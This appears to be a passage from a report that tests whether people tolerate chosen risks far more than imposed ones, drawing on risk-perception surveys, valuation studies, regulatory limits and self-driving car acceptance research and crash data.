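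Psychologists later called these factors dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, frightening, fatal and able to kill many people at once. In later studies, this factor also included an unfair division of risks and benefits. A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, its effects are delayed or hard to observe, and neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well.

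Nuclear power showed how useful the factors were. In *Rating the Risks*, an earlier report on the same kind of survey, nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale for every undesirable characteristic. Respondents considered its risks involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They were much calmer about X-rays, another source of radiation. Almost 40 per cent expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas an official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths.

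Slovic and colleagues also found that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the more strongly lay respondents wanted strict regulation to reduce its risk. Experts' judgments were much less related to either factor and mostly followed expected annual deaths. A technology can therefore kill few people and still provoke strong demands for limits, the reaction Starr attributed to a lack of choice.

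Voluntariness has no settled place in this scheme. Fox-Glassman and Weber report how closely each scale tracked each factor, from −1 to 1. In 1978, the figure for voluntariness was 0.89 with unknown risk and 0.03 with dread risk. Hazards rated as involuntary tended to be new and poorly understood, and the ratings were almost unrelated to dread. In 2013, the figures were 0.64 and 0.65. The samples are too small to compare the two years properly, so part of this shift may be chance. In both surveys, though, the two factors together accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the voluntariness ratings, which leaves very little that is specific to choice.

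### What thirty hazards can't separate

In the 2013 survey, the activities that people considered involuntary also tended to seem uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.80), new (0.71) and poorly known to the people exposed (0.64). To isolate the effect of choice, a researcher needs hazards that break this pattern, such as risks that people choose but cannot control. Air travel is one example, because people rated it about average for voluntariness but less controllable than every other activity except nuclear power. Few of the other 29 activities are as useful, so any estimate of the effect of choice alone depends on a small number of unusual cases.

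Because ratings of voluntariness and control correlate at 0.80, the variance of the estimated effect of either one is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.80²), or about 2.8 times what it would be if they were unrelated. Voluntariness also overlaps with other scales, which can increase the variance of its estimated effect further.

In 1978, voluntariness was almost unrelated to how risky people thought an activity was, with a correlation of 0.08. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk rose by a statistically significant 10.2 points with each step towards involuntary, on a scale where the group averages ran from 17 to 77. These two results do not by themselves show that Americans had become more sensitive to imposed risks.

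But 0.08 is a simple correlation, while 10.2 comes from a regression, which estimates the effect of voluntariness with the other eight scales held constant. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend. In the same regression, perceived risk also rises by 14.7 points for each step in how well people can control an activity, and by 17.3 points for each step in how well the people exposed know its dangers. These results make more sense as a description of this list than as general psychology, since handguns, smoking, fire fighting and police work had some of the highest risk scores on it.

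More respondents would not help much, because each activity supplies only one data point, its average rating. The regression estimates nine effects and a baseline from 30 of these averages. A thousand respondents would make the averages more precise, but there would still be 30 activities with the same overlapping features. Averaging also hides disagreement between people, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that it probably makes individuals look more consistent than they are.

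Even a perfect correlation would not show the direction of influence. Respondents rate everything in one sitting, and someone who already hates nuclear power may call it involuntary for that reason. Political decisions can also influence which risks are involuntary. In the 2013 data, perceived benefits rose by 15.6 points for each step toward involuntary on the scale. Fox-Glassman and Weber explain this by arguing that society is more likely to impose a risky technology on people when its benefits are large. If so, a comparison of chosen and imposed hazards is partly a comparison of pastimes and infrastructure.

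By the public's own ratings, Starr was wrong to class cars and airlines as involuntary. In 2013, respondents rated motor vehicles 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint of 4. Electric power, the third technology he classed as involuntary, was rated 4.24, just on the involuntary side. The average rating across all 30 activities was 0.39 higher in 1978, but adding that much to the 2013 ratings would still leave cars and aircraft on the voluntary side. However, the motor vehicle rating, like Starr's figure for cars, does not separate drivers from pedestrians.

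The surveys show nothing close to Starr's thousandfold gap. Acceptable risk ratings in 2013 ranged from 2.4 for skiing to 67.7 for handguns, so the highest rating on the list was about 28 times the lowest. But this is weak evidence against Starr, because people do not rate dangers in proportion to deaths. Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, which narrows the differences between their estimates.

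The wording of a question can also change the answer. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor in which people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly put it at 393 per 100,000 cases. Other respondents learned that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and then estimated how many die, which implied a rate of 6 per 100,000. If a small change in wording can move an estimate more than sixtyfold, rating surveys can't reliably show whether the gap is a factor of 20 or 1,000.

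### AI surveys without a voluntariness scale

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of three AI surveys from a group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The researchers wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards", and showed a random 15 to each of 1,100 people chosen to represent the German population. Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky and useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

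On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating was +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Brauner and colleagues then calculated weights showing how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit each predicted overall value. The weights are expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. A risk weight of −0.49 means that a statement rated one standard deviation riskier than another, but equally beneficial, is expected to be rated about half a standard deviation lower in overall value.

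*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the same German respondents with 119 academic AI researchers, most of them also in Germany. The third study, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), put the 71 statements to 52 people from Germany and 60 from China. Both groups were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit, so they can't represent either country.

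| Sample | People | Weight of perceived risk | Weight of perceived benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| German public, comparing statements | 1,100 | −0.490 | +0.672 |
| German public, comparing people | 1,100 | −0.361 | +0.703 |
| Academic AI experts, comparing people | 119 | −0.195 | +0.623 |
| Convenience sample, Germany | 52 | −0.337 | +0.715 |
| Convenience sample, China | 60 | −0.463 | +0.484 |

The first two rows come from the same survey answers. One shows why some statements about AI got a better overall rating than others, and the other shows why some people rated AI more favourably than others did. Benefit carries more weight than risk in every row. It has about three times the weight of risk among the experts, about twice the weight among the German public, and only slightly more in the Chinese sample.

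When Brauner and colleagues compared the statements, risk and benefit explained over 96 per cent of the differences in overall value. That fit is suspiciously good, because "useful" and "positive" are nearly the same question, and the average answers to them correlated at 0.90. The weights show that people like AI developments they find useful and dislike those they find dangerous, but not why they find a development dangerous, which is what voluntariness would help explain.

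None of the three studies measured voluntariness. In the most recent, published in 2025, Brauner and colleagues give the wording of all five questions. Two are about risk, one to the respondent and one to society as a whole, and none is about whether the people exposed would have a choice. The question about risk to society might have picked up some concern for third parties, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk. The three studies also had no separate scales for control, familiarity or dread, although their method is based directly on the one from 1978.

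There are still hints of Starr's pattern in the German ratings, but the ratings would look the same if choice did not matter at all. Brauner and colleagues report that the three riskiest statements were that criminals misuse AI, that AI supervises people's private lives and that AI determines warfare. Among the least risky were that AI is humorous and that it keeps elderly people company in conversation. People do not choose to be victims of crime or targets of surveillance, but crime and war are also malicious or deadly, unlike humor.

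The statements also leave unclear whether the respondent is using the AI or is a bystander. Of all 71 statements, Germans thought the most likely to come true was that AI would drive cars independently. A respondent rating the personal risk of that could be imagining being a passenger or a pedestrian.

Brauner and colleagues also review research that comes a little closer to the question of choice. In a British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, participants felt powerless over the development of AI, which they thought governments and companies were driving. They were objecting to a lack of choice about AI as a whole, and may still have willingly used some AI products. A meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues found that familiarity and trust reduce the perceived risk of AI built for specific tasks, and that privacy worries increase it.

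Adding a voluntariness scale to these surveys would be easy, but it would bring back the overlaps that spoiled the older data. It would be better to split each technology by the person's position in relation to it. Slovic and colleagues describe surveys that similarly split nuclear power into items such as uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents. A survey about driverless taxis could ask some people about riding in one and others about walking past one. The car would be equally new and well understood in both versions, and neither person would be steering it, but only the passenger would get the benefit of a ride.

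## How large the gap is in payment studies and official limits

Unlike ratings on a seven-point scale, amounts of money and numbers of deaths can be compared as ratios. Since the 1980s, economists have asked people what they would pay to reduce different risks, or which deaths they would want a government to prevent first. Regulators have also set limits that allow workers more risk than the public. The ratios from these studies and limits are all far below Starr's factor of a thousand, though they do not all measure the same thing.

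### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for a safety improvement expected to prevent one death among them. It is not the amount for which any one of them would agree to die. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) gives the example of a measure that cuts the yearly chance of dying on the road by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it prevents one death, though nobody can say whose. If each person would pay £20 for the measure, the value of a statistical life is £2 million.

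A researcher can measure the effect of choice by asking what people would pay for the same reduction in an imposed risk. If they would pay £30 each, the value rises to £3 million, 1.5 times the value for a chosen risk.

Economists can also infer these values from behaviour, most commonly from the extra pay that people get for dangerous jobs, according to *Valuation of Health Risks*. But bystanders get no such pay, so wages cannot show how much more people mind an imposed risk. That comparison has to come from surveys, and survey answers about tiny probabilities are unreliable. In a British survey of 1,103 people in 1982, the average answers implied a value of £2.21 million when a car safety feature cut the yearly risk of death by 2 in 100,000, but only £1.21 million when it cut the risk by 5 in 100,000. Since the value changed by a factor of 1.8 for the same hazard, a ratio of 1.5 between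 two different hazards could easily be due to the questionnaire.

Many researchers therefore leave money out. They describe two programmes that cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths from different causes, ask which one the respondent would choose, and then vary the number of deaths prevented until the respondent considers the two equally good. Someone who thinks preventing 10 deaths of one kind is as good as preventing 15 of another has a ratio of 1.5.

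### Trains, cars and pollution

In 1994 British Rail began using two values for a prevented death. It used the government's figure for roads, £715,330, where passengers had a good deal of control, as in single-death accidents on platforms. It used £2 million, or 2.8 times as much, where a risk was already high or affected many people with little or no control. The multiplier came from the judgment of experts. The six factors they allowed for included lack of control, dread and blame, but not whether passengers had chosen the risk.

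Researchers found a much smaller premium than that when they asked the public. In 1994 they asked 30 small groups, about 220 people in all, who used both the London Underground and cars, to compare preventing 25 to 30 deaths in small Underground accidents with preventing the same number on the roads. The Underground scheme was preferred by 41 per cent and the road scheme by 15 per cent, while 44 per cent thought them equally good. On average, respondents gave an Underground death 1.51 times the weight of a road death.

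The researchers later decided that a simple average had inflated this ratio. If half of a group gives deaths from A twice the weight of deaths from B, and the other half does the reverse, the average of their ratios (2 and ½) is 1.25, whether A is compared with B or B with A. With a method that gives such a group a ratio of 1, the Underground figure fell to 1.16.

In a 1998 survey of 130 people in England and Wales, respondents gave rail deaths 0.83 times the weight of road deaths. Soon afterwards, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, and the Health and Safety Executive paid for a second survey of 150 people, many of them regular rail users. The ratio rose to 1.003 overall and was 1.157 among those who travelled at least 1,000 miles a year by train. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002) concluded in *Public perceptions of risk and preference-based values of safety* that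 perceptions of a hazard affected people's priorities, but much less than the official differences in value suggested.

People may still care about control or dread when the ratio is near 1. Jones-Lee and Spackman think that people dread rail accidents more than road accidents, but that the very low chance of dying in a rail accident offsets the dread. These surveys are also a poor test of voluntariness, because drivers and rail passengers both choose to travel. The two risks differ mainly in who controls the vehicle, how people imagine the death and how likely it is.

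*Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs* (Subramanian and Cropper, 2000) included risks that people clearly do not choose, such as industrial air pollution. In a 1993 telephone survey, 1,013 American adults chose between public health programmes and pollution controls. When both saved the same number of lives, respondents preferred controlling industrial air pollution to smoking education by 55 per cent to 45, and a ban on pesticides on fruit to radon control in homes by 72 per cent to 28. Subramanian and Cropper then varied the number of lives saved to find the point at which the median respondent would be indifferent. In all six pairs, that point came when one programme saved no more than 2.5 times as many lives as the other.

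Actual spending differed much more. Subramanian and Cropper cite estimates of $20,000 to $90,000 per year of life saved by annual mammograms for women over 50, and about $5 million per year of life saved by limiting benzene in the air. An analyst who inferred preferences from spending, much as Starr inferred them from deaths, would conclude that the public cares 55 to 250 times more about benzene. The survey does not support a ratio that large, at least for the median respondent. For 20 to 30 per cent of respondents, though, no ratio exists, because they chose pollution control however many lives the other programme would save. A determined minority of that size could influence what a government does.

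Smoking and factory smoke differ in much more than whether people choose to be exposed. The best predictors of people's decisions were how serious they thought the risk was and whether they thought the programme would work, was the government's responsibility and was fairly funded.

### Changing the blame and keeping the death

A cleaner test keeps the death the same. In a study reported in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), 313 people compared pairs of scenarios that differed in the number of deaths, the victims' age, their suffering and who was most to blame. In one practice question, 15 people over 60 died after a year or two of slightly poorer health, and only the blame differed. About 74 per cent thought the deaths were worse when business or government was to blame, and 23 per cent thought they were worse when the victims were to blame.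 When asked why, some respondents wrote that the victims of business or government had no choice, but others wrote that those victims were not at fault or had trusted somebody to keep them safe.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and used it to compare lung cancer deaths from asbestos with those from smoking. When age and suffering were the same, one asbestos death weighed 1.5 times as much as one smoking death.

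The figure of 1.5 probably understates the difference, because respondents gave surprisingly little weight to the number of deaths. In the model, doubling the number of deaths makes an outcome only about 1.23 times worse (2^0.3), so it takes nearly four smoking deaths to match the badness of one asbestos death (4^0.3 is about 1.5). It takes about ten in another version of the model, which fitted the main data better but predicted some other answers less well. When respondents knew the causes, three-quarters judged 25 deaths from asbestos worse than 50 from smoking, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio as low as 1.5.

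Blame also accounts for much of the difference between trains and cars in this model. Although the decision to travel by car is the same in each case, a rail passenger's death weighs 1.73 times as much as a car user's if the car user was to blame, 1.42 times if nobody was, and 1.16 times if somebody else was.

Pedestrians come closest to the third parties in this report's AI cases. When Chilton and colleagues told respondents who the victims were, 74 per cent thought that 15 pedestrian deaths were worse than 25 driver deaths, even though the pedestrians were over 60, the drivers were under 40, and people generally considered the deaths of younger people worse. But the drivers had caused their own deaths, so the answers do not show how people would compare a pedestrian's death with that of a careful driver or a passenger.

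The rail industry had a practical reason to ask about blame, since people behaving irresponsibly or illegally made up more than three-quarters of deaths on the railway. In 2006 Jones-Lee and other researchers surveyed almost 3,000 people in Britain, some face to face and some online. They gave the death of a responsible adult passenger in a train accident a weight of 1 and measured other deaths against it. The death of a responsible passenger who tripped and fell from the platform got 0.86, and that of a drunk passenger who fell from the platform got 0.33. Both passengers had chosen to take the train and died in the same kind of fall, but the responsible passenger's death counted 2.6 times as much.

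### Sunstein's objection and the trespassing children

In *Bad Deaths*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1997) accepts that people will pay more to avoid deaths that are dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed, but doubts that all these preferences should guide policy. He argues that hardly any risk is wholly involuntary, and that the important question is how much people would have to give up to avoid it. A family that breathes a city's dirty air could move away, but that would mean leaving their jobs and friends. When people call the family's risk involuntary, they may mean that the family would have to give up too much to move, that it did not know about the pollution or that the factory is to blame. An analyst who has already counted these things would count them twice by adding a premium for involuntariness.

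The rail survey fits the part of this argument about blame. A child trespasser taking a short cut across the line got a weight of 0.70, and one vandalising something got 0.51. Both children chose to go on to the railway and could have stayed off it, so neither choice nor how hard the risk was to avoid readily explains the difference. An adult taking the same short cut got 0.41, perhaps because respondents held the adult more responsible or because they valued a child's life more.

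Blame and choice partly overlap, however. People blame the vandal partly because the vandal chose to be there, and Subramanian and Cropper measured voluntariness by asking how much people were to blame for being exposed. To separate the effects of blame and choice, a survey would need to compare victims who are equally innocent but differ in whether they chose the risk, such as a passenger in a derailed train and a resident whose house the train hits. The 2006 comparisons did not include such a contrast, because everyone in them had gone to the railway themselves.

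*Annexe 4* (2020), a British government review of 32 articles, likewise rates the evidence that responsibility affects people's valuations as stronger than the evidence that voluntariness does. Carlsson and colleagues, for instance, found that people would pay more to prevent a road death if somebody else caused the accident. Tsuge and colleagues found an effect of voluntariness in Japan, but two other teams found none.

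After the 2006 survey, the researchers recommended that the rail industry value the death of someone behaving irresponsibly or illegally at about 40 per cent of the usual figure. According to Jones-Lee and Spackman, the industry's safety board kept one value for everyone, apparently because it doubted it could legally defend the discount.

### Limits for workers and for the public

Official limits on risk are stricter for the public than for workers. The Health and Safety Executive puts the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk for workers at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. When somebody imposes the risk on the public for the sake of society as a whole, the boundary is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the workers' limit, according to a passage that Chilton and colleagues quote. Yet the regulator recommends the same value for preventing a death in every setting except cancer, where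 it doubles the figure.

The ratio is somewhat larger for radiation limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 millisievert a year for the public. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the harm the dose is likely to do.) Radiation regulators assume that cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to dose, so the limit for workers allows roughly twenty times as much risk as the limit for the public.

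These limits are yearly, whereas Starr counted deaths per hour of exposure. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, but someone living beside a plant could be exposed for all 8,760 hours. Per hour, the ratio of 10 becomes about 44 and the ratio of 20 becomes about 88. Even with this conversion, the most generous reasonable one, both ratios are less than a tenth of Starr's.

Workers' risk is only partly voluntary. They accept the job, receive a wage and usually get training and protective equipment, but many have no comparable job to go to. Jones-Lee and Spackman also question the assumption that workers know how dangerous their jobs are. If some of the workers' risk is involuntary, these ratios understate how much stricter a regulator would be with a purely imposed risk than with a freely chosen one. But the public includes babies and sick people, who may need more protection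 for reasons unrelated to choice.

A limit for "the public" also covers people with very different amounts of choice. In Fischhoff's example, a middle-aged employee lives by a plant's gate for the cheap housing and short commute, while a child lives there because the parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived. A limit on risk at the plant's boundary is the same for both. Fischhoff also reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the standards of many institutions and found no level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. The agency listed voluntariness as one consideration, along with severity, familiarity, compensation and the available alternatives.

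### Why a payment ratio is not a tolerance ratio

The table compares these figures with Starr's. In the rows on payments and priorities, a ratio above 1 means people or officials give more weight to preventing the first death or running the first programme. In the rows on limits, the ratio is the risk allowed to workers divided by the risk allowed to the public.

| Comparison | What differs apart from choice | Ratio |
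|---|---|---|
| Rail v. road deaths, surveys of 1998 and 2000 (Jones-Lee and Spackman) | Vehicle, control, dread, likelihood | 0.83 and 1.003 |
| Underground v. road deaths, 1994 survey (Jones-Lee and Spackman) | Vehicle, control, dread, likelihood | 1.16 (first estimate 1.51) |
| Pollution control v. public health programmes (Subramanian and Cropper) | Hazard, effectiveness, funding | At most 2.5 for the median respondent |
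| British Rail's higher v. lower value, 1994 (Jones-Lee and Spackman) | Control, dread, number of people at risk | 2.8 |
| Asbestos v. smoking cancer (Chilton and colleagues) | Blame | 1.5 per death; about 4 to 10 when trading numbers of deaths |
| Careful v. drunk passenger falling from a platform (Jones-Lee and Spackman) | Blame; both chose to travel | 2.6 |
| British limits for workers v. the public (Chilton and colleagues) | Wages, training, age, health | 10 a year; about 44 per hour |
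| Radiation limits for workers v. the public | Wages, training, age, health | 20 a year; about 88 per hour |
| Starr's voluntary v. involuntary activities | Almost everything about the activity | About 1,000 |

The survey ratios show how much more people would give up to prevent one death than another. The official limits and Starr's figure concern how large a risk may become before somebody refuses it. In a simple case the two kinds of ratio would agree. Suppose an activity is worth £200 a year to someone who values a statistical life at £2 million when the risk is chosen. They should then tolerate a yearly chance of death of up to £200 ÷ £2 million, or 1 in 10,000. If the value rises to £3 million when somebody else imposes the risk, the tolerable chance falls to 1 in 15,000, and both ratios are 1.5. For tolerance to fall a thousandfold, the person would have to value a statistical life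 at £2 billion when the risk is imposed.

Unequal benefits can produce the same result much more easily. If the value stays at £2 million but the person gets only 20p a year from the activity, the tolerable chance of death falls a thousandfold, to 1 in 10 million, for reasons unrelated to choice. A tolerated probability also depends on whether a safer alternative exists and what it costs, whereas a priority survey removes such differences by making the programmes cost the same. The limits for workers and the public therefore cannot show how much of their tenfold or twentyfold difference comes from choice.

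Payment studies may still understate how much people object to imposed risks, because they ask what people would pay for protection rather than how much compensation they would require to accept the risk. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, points out that wealth limits what people can pay but not the compensation they can require, and that the difference between the two amounts probably grows with the size of the risk. It can be large even for an injury that heals. In British interviews with 167 people in 1997, respondents would pay an average of £5,258 to avoid an injury that meant two weeks in hospital and a slow but full recovery, but wanted an average of £33,746 to put up with it. The medians, which a few extreme answers affect less, were £3,000 and £10,000.

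When people never agreed to a risk, the compensation they would require to accept it seems a fairer measure than what they would pay to avoid it. Asking pedestrians what they would pay for safer driverless cars assumes that the company has the right to endanger them unless they pay.

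## Self-driving cars and the other people on the road

Self-driving cars are the AI systems most like the hazards Starr studied, because the harm they cause is death and injury. If the direction claim is right, people should set a stricter limit on the risk to a pedestrian than on the risk to the passenger who ordered the ride. Researchers have rarely asked people to compare the two. Experiments usually compare a self-driving car with a human driver, and the results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether people tolerate a risk more when they choose it.

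### How much safer than a human driver

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. About half judged a series of death rates from ordinary traffic, and the rest judged the same rates from self-driving traffic. The rates ranged from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million. Respondents marked each rate as one they would never accept, find hard to accept, find easy to accept or fully accept. The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve for each kind of traffic showing how acceptance fell as the death rate rose. The death rate that a given share of respondents, such as half, would accept was four to five times lower for self-driving traffic than for ordinary traffic.

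Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked 549 people in South Korea similar questions. Respondents there required self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers in terms of deaths, compared with 4.7 times in China. For injuries, the multiples were 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage they were 3.5 in both countries.

In the same surveys, half of the South Koreans would accept self-driving cars only if they killed no more than about one person in 450,000 a year, which was 38 times below the country's actual rate of road deaths. For half of the Chinese respondents, the accepted rate was 376 times below the actual one. These gaps are closer to Starr's factor of a thousand, but most of their size comes from respondents also finding human driving too dangerous. Human driving would have to become 8 times safer to satisfy half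 of the South Koreans, and 90 times safer to satisfy half of the Chinese. Compared with the human driving they would accept, respondents again wanted self-driving cars to be four or five times safer.

Respondents in these surveys were not told whether the people killed were passengers or pedestrians. A typical item gave a risk of one road-crash death per 10,000 people per year, with the same wording for both kinds of car. The multiple therefore measures what people want in return for replacing the driver, and should not be read as what they want in return for having no choice.

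In fact, people also demand extra safety for rides they would choose. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students and then 273 South Korean students to imagine taking a taxi. For some of them a human drove it, for others it drove itself, and in both cases it was exactly as safe as the average human driver. On a ten-point scale, the Chinese students' acceptance of the risk was 5.4 with a human driver and 4.7 without one. The South Koreans' was 4.6 and 4.0. Both groups reported much more fear and dread of the self-driving taxi, but the statistical analysis traced their lower acceptance to lower trust, not to fear. When the researchers told another 120 South Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, acceptance matched that of the human-driven one. (A sample that small could miss a modest difference.)

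*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three American studies of 4,566 people in total, which also concern only riding. In the first, 1,745 people gave the minimum safety level at which they would accept a ride from a service such as Uber, with or without a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver. More people would accept a ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car, both at 75 per cent fewer accidents and at 90 per cent fewer.

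Part of the demand comes from people's high opinion of their own driving. The median respondent believed that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted safer self-driving cars. But when Shariff and colleagues told some participants in the third study that people commonly overrate their driving, those participants lowered their estimates of their own driving and the standard they set for human drivers, while their standard for self-driving cars barely changed. On average, people in that study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. These figures are ranks, so they cannot be converted into multiples like Liu's.

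High safety standards can harm third parties too. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Groves, which estimated that it would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years to allow self-driving cars onto the roads when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect. Some of the people saved would presumably be pedestrians, who remain at risk from human drivers while the cars are held back.

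### The same person as passenger and pedestrian

Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, came closest to the right comparison. In a 2016 online survey, 925 people in the UK rated the risk of various kinds of transport from several positions, including as a passenger in a car and as a pedestrian near one, in heavy traffic. They rated self-driving cars as riskier than human-driven cars for a passenger but less risky for a pedestrian.

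If the lack of choice made the cars seem more dangerous, one might expect the opposite. But this doesn't refute the direction claim, because Hulse and colleagues measured how much danger people saw, not how much they would tolerate, and a pedestrian has no more choice about a human-driven car than about a self-driving one. The respondents were also volunteers, and they answered two years before a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian. Perhaps they thought a computer would at least notice them at a crossing, but disliked giving up control as passengers.

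Other evidence points the other way. In *Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, pedestrians were less willing than drivers or cyclists to share the road with fully automated cars. But none of these people had chosen the automated car, so the pedestrians may have been more reluctant simply because they have no car body to protect them.

*Autonomy bias* (Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short videos of pedestrians and cars at crossings without traffic lights. Humans were driving all the cars, but the researchers described a random half of them as self-driving. People rated the same encounter as slightly less safe and comfortable when they believed that no human was driving. A self-driving car could make up for this for the average person by leaving pedestrians an extra 0.4 seconds as it passed, but would have to leave 3.7 seconds to satisfy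 85 per cent of the population. The pedestrian's lack of choice was the same under both labels, so it cannot account for the difference in ratings.

The two positions do conflict when a car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. According to Liu, Wang and Vincent, a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people hoped others would buy cars that sacrifice passengers for the greater good, but preferred to ride in cars that protect passengers no matter what. The first preference fits the direction claim because it puts the loss on the person who chose to travel. But sacrificing the passenger also saves more lives, which is reason enough to prefer it. A better test would make the car choose between one passenger and one pedestrian. The second preference suggests a risk in leaving the choice to customers, who would buy cars that protect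 bystanders less than they think cars should.

One person interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) felt responsible for choosing to ride, reasoning that if the car had an accident, it would not have happened without their decision. People who think this way may well want a stricter standard for bystanders than for themselves. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people for the highest injury rate they would allow among a fleet's passengers and among the pedestrians it encounters, which none of these studies did.

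### Risk per million miles

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes a running record of its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

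The crash record only roughly separates people inside the car from people outside it. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo counts 7 crashes that involved a pedestrian and caused an injury, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. Those are rates of 0.026 and 0.34 per million miles. There is no matching count of injured passengers, and the nearest substitute is the rate of crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself.

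| Group | Measure | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Human rate ÷ Waymo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers (rough substitute) | Airbag goes off in the car | 0.05 | 1.06 | about 21 |
| Pedestrians | Crash with an injury | 0.026 | 0.34 | about 13 |
| Cyclists | Crash with an injury | 0.033 | 0.24 | about 7 |
| Motorcyclists | Crash with an injury | 0.029 | 0.16 | about 5 |

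Every group in the table does better with Waymo than with human drivers, and passengers seem to gain most. But airbag deployment is an imperfect measure of injury. An airbag can go off in a crash that hurts no one, or in a car with nobody in it, and a rear-end collision can hurt a passenger without setting one off. Waymo's largest group of injury crashes is 88 front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, and its tables do not show which vehicle the injured people were in.

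Seven crashes is also a small number, so by chance alone the true pedestrian rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.05 per million miles, or 6 to 33 times lower than the human rate. The human rate includes an upward correction because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without it, the 93 expected pedestrian crashes would fall to about 63, still nine times Waymo's seven.

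Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and crashes in which nothing touched its car. It includes crashes regardless of fault and records the worst injury to anyone in the whole crash sequence. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* reports that in July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two Waymo riders said they were hurt too. This counts as one serious-injury crash, though the people reported hurt include both riders who chose the Waymo and a pedestrian hit by a different car.

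Starr measured risk in deaths, which cannot yet be used to compare Waymo with human drivers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) gives an estimate of 36,640 road deaths in the United States in 2025. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the national rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect only about three deaths over the whole distance Waymo has driven, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because the numbers are too small for a reliable comparison. Even a single death can be hard to classify. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him, causing him to strike a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

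A person's risk also depends on exposure, which is one of the inputs to a comparison like Starr's. Suppose a passenger rides 1,000 miles a year. At 0.05 airbag crashes per million miles, the passenger's chance of being in a crash that sets off the car's airbag is 1 in 20,000 a year. Now suppose the fleet drives 50 million miles a year in a city where a million people walk. At 0.026 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, it has 1.3 such crashes a year, so each person's chance of being hurt in one is roughly 1 in 770,000 a year.

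So the passenger's risk is about twice the pedestrian's per mile driven, and nearly 40 times the pedestrian's per person. The per-person ratio is larger because a passenger is in the car for the whole trip, while each pedestrian encounters the fleet only occasionally. It would be just as large if nobody minded imposed risk, and it could reach a thousand with fewer cars or more pedestrians. An analyst following Starr would therefore be wrong to treat it as a measure of the public's preference between chosen and imposed risk.

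### After a car hits someone

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, but Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to monitor it. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the operator was distracted by her phone until half a second before the impact, and could have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. The Yavapai County Attorney announced that Uber would not face criminal charges.

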